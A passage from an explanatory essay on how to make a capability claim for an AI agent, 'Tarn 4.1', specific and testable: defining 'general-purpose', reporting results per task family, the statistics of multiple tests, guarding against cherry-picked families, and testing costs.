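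The domain can also be too small to be useful. The tester can measure how much of the work it covers, with little extra effort, by drawing from all the reports the companies submit and setting aside the ineligible ones. If it takes 400 draws to find 100 eligible reports, the claim covers about a quarter of the work. The developer should publish that share beside the success rate.

Finally, the product page still calls Tarn "general-purpose". A buyer who sees that word above a figure of 90% may reasonably assume that Tarn performs about as well on other tasks, such as booking travel or checking contracts. The combined claim neither supports nor contradicts that assumption.

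### Making "general-purpose" testable

The developer must first decide what the word means. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* describes a more general agent as one that works in a new setting without customization, and treats generality as a spectrum. By this definition, Tarn would have to use the same version and settings for every kind of task. The study behind the leaderboard, *General Agent Evaluation*, compared five agents with three models on six benchmarks in software engineering, customer service, research and personal assistance.

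The agent should also have all its tools available throughout the test. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents one large pool of tools for every task, because real users don't select the right tools before making a request. An agent that does well with only the expense tools loaded may choose the wrong tool when it also has a hundred others.

The word *general* also needs a stated range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines generality relative to a distribution of tasks, so an agent that is general for one mix of work may not be for another. Tarn's developer could name ten task families, such as expense reports, supplier invoices, travel bookings and meeting notes, and describe the population of tasks in each. The claim might then be that *Tarn 4.1 succeeds on at least 90% of tasks in each of the ten families*.

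The tester draws 100 tasks from each family and reports both the mean success rate and the lowest. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tasks in nine families and 30% in the tenth has a mean of 90.3%, so a reader who saw only the mean would miss the weak family. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that two systems with the same mean can fail on quite different tasks.

Zhu and colleagues report results this way in AGIBenchmark, publishing each task family's result beside the average. The benchmark has 24 families in eight groups, including a family in which the agent reviews expense claims. Across the 15 models, agents completed 26 of 45 attempts at finance tasks but only 8 of 45 at data analysis. However, each family has only one task, so the results can't establish a success rate for any family.

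Testing ten families creates more chances to reject a true claim. If Tarn's true success rate were 90% in every family, at least one family would fail under the limit of 84 about a third of the time. Lowering the limit to 81 successes in each family cuts this to about 5%, but it also makes each test less likely to detect a shortfall. A family with a true rate of 80% would now fail only 64% of the time. The tester could use more tasks per family to compensate.

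The developer might still choose ten families that suit Tarn. To prevent this, it could publish a list of 50 families and let the tester draw ten at random after the developer has fixed the version. If Tarn did badly in ten of the 50, the draw would miss all ten only about 8% of the time. Tarn would be general-purpose with respect to that list, and buyers could check whether the list includes the work they need done.

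### The four versions compared

The combined claim costs much more to test than the others. Two accountants who each spend half an hour per report on 100 reports need 100 hours in total. Checking another 200 reports for serious errors, at ten minutes each, adds about 33 hours. Tarn's own runs would cost at most $900. The developer could spread the cost over many customers, but would have to pay most of it again for each new version.

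| | Operating conditions | Card entry | Benchmark score | Combined claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | High for the inputs, with no success rate | High for one past test, low for future use | High for the listed tasks, low for a customer's work | High for the system, tasks and success rate |
| Testability | Only the boundary is easy to test | Outsiders can check the record if they can see it | Good if the tasks, version and settings are available | Good for anyone with access to Tarn 4.1 and 100 eligible reports |
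| Resistance to stretching | Low, because "files" can mean almost anything | Low, because readers join the result to the intended use | Low once the benchmark's name drops out of the sentence | High while the terms stay attached, except for the word "general-purpose" |
| Cost | Low: a few hours of writing and some trial reports | Low if the tests already exist | Moderate: computing costs, plus the upkeep of the benchmark | High: about 133 hours of accountants' time for each version |
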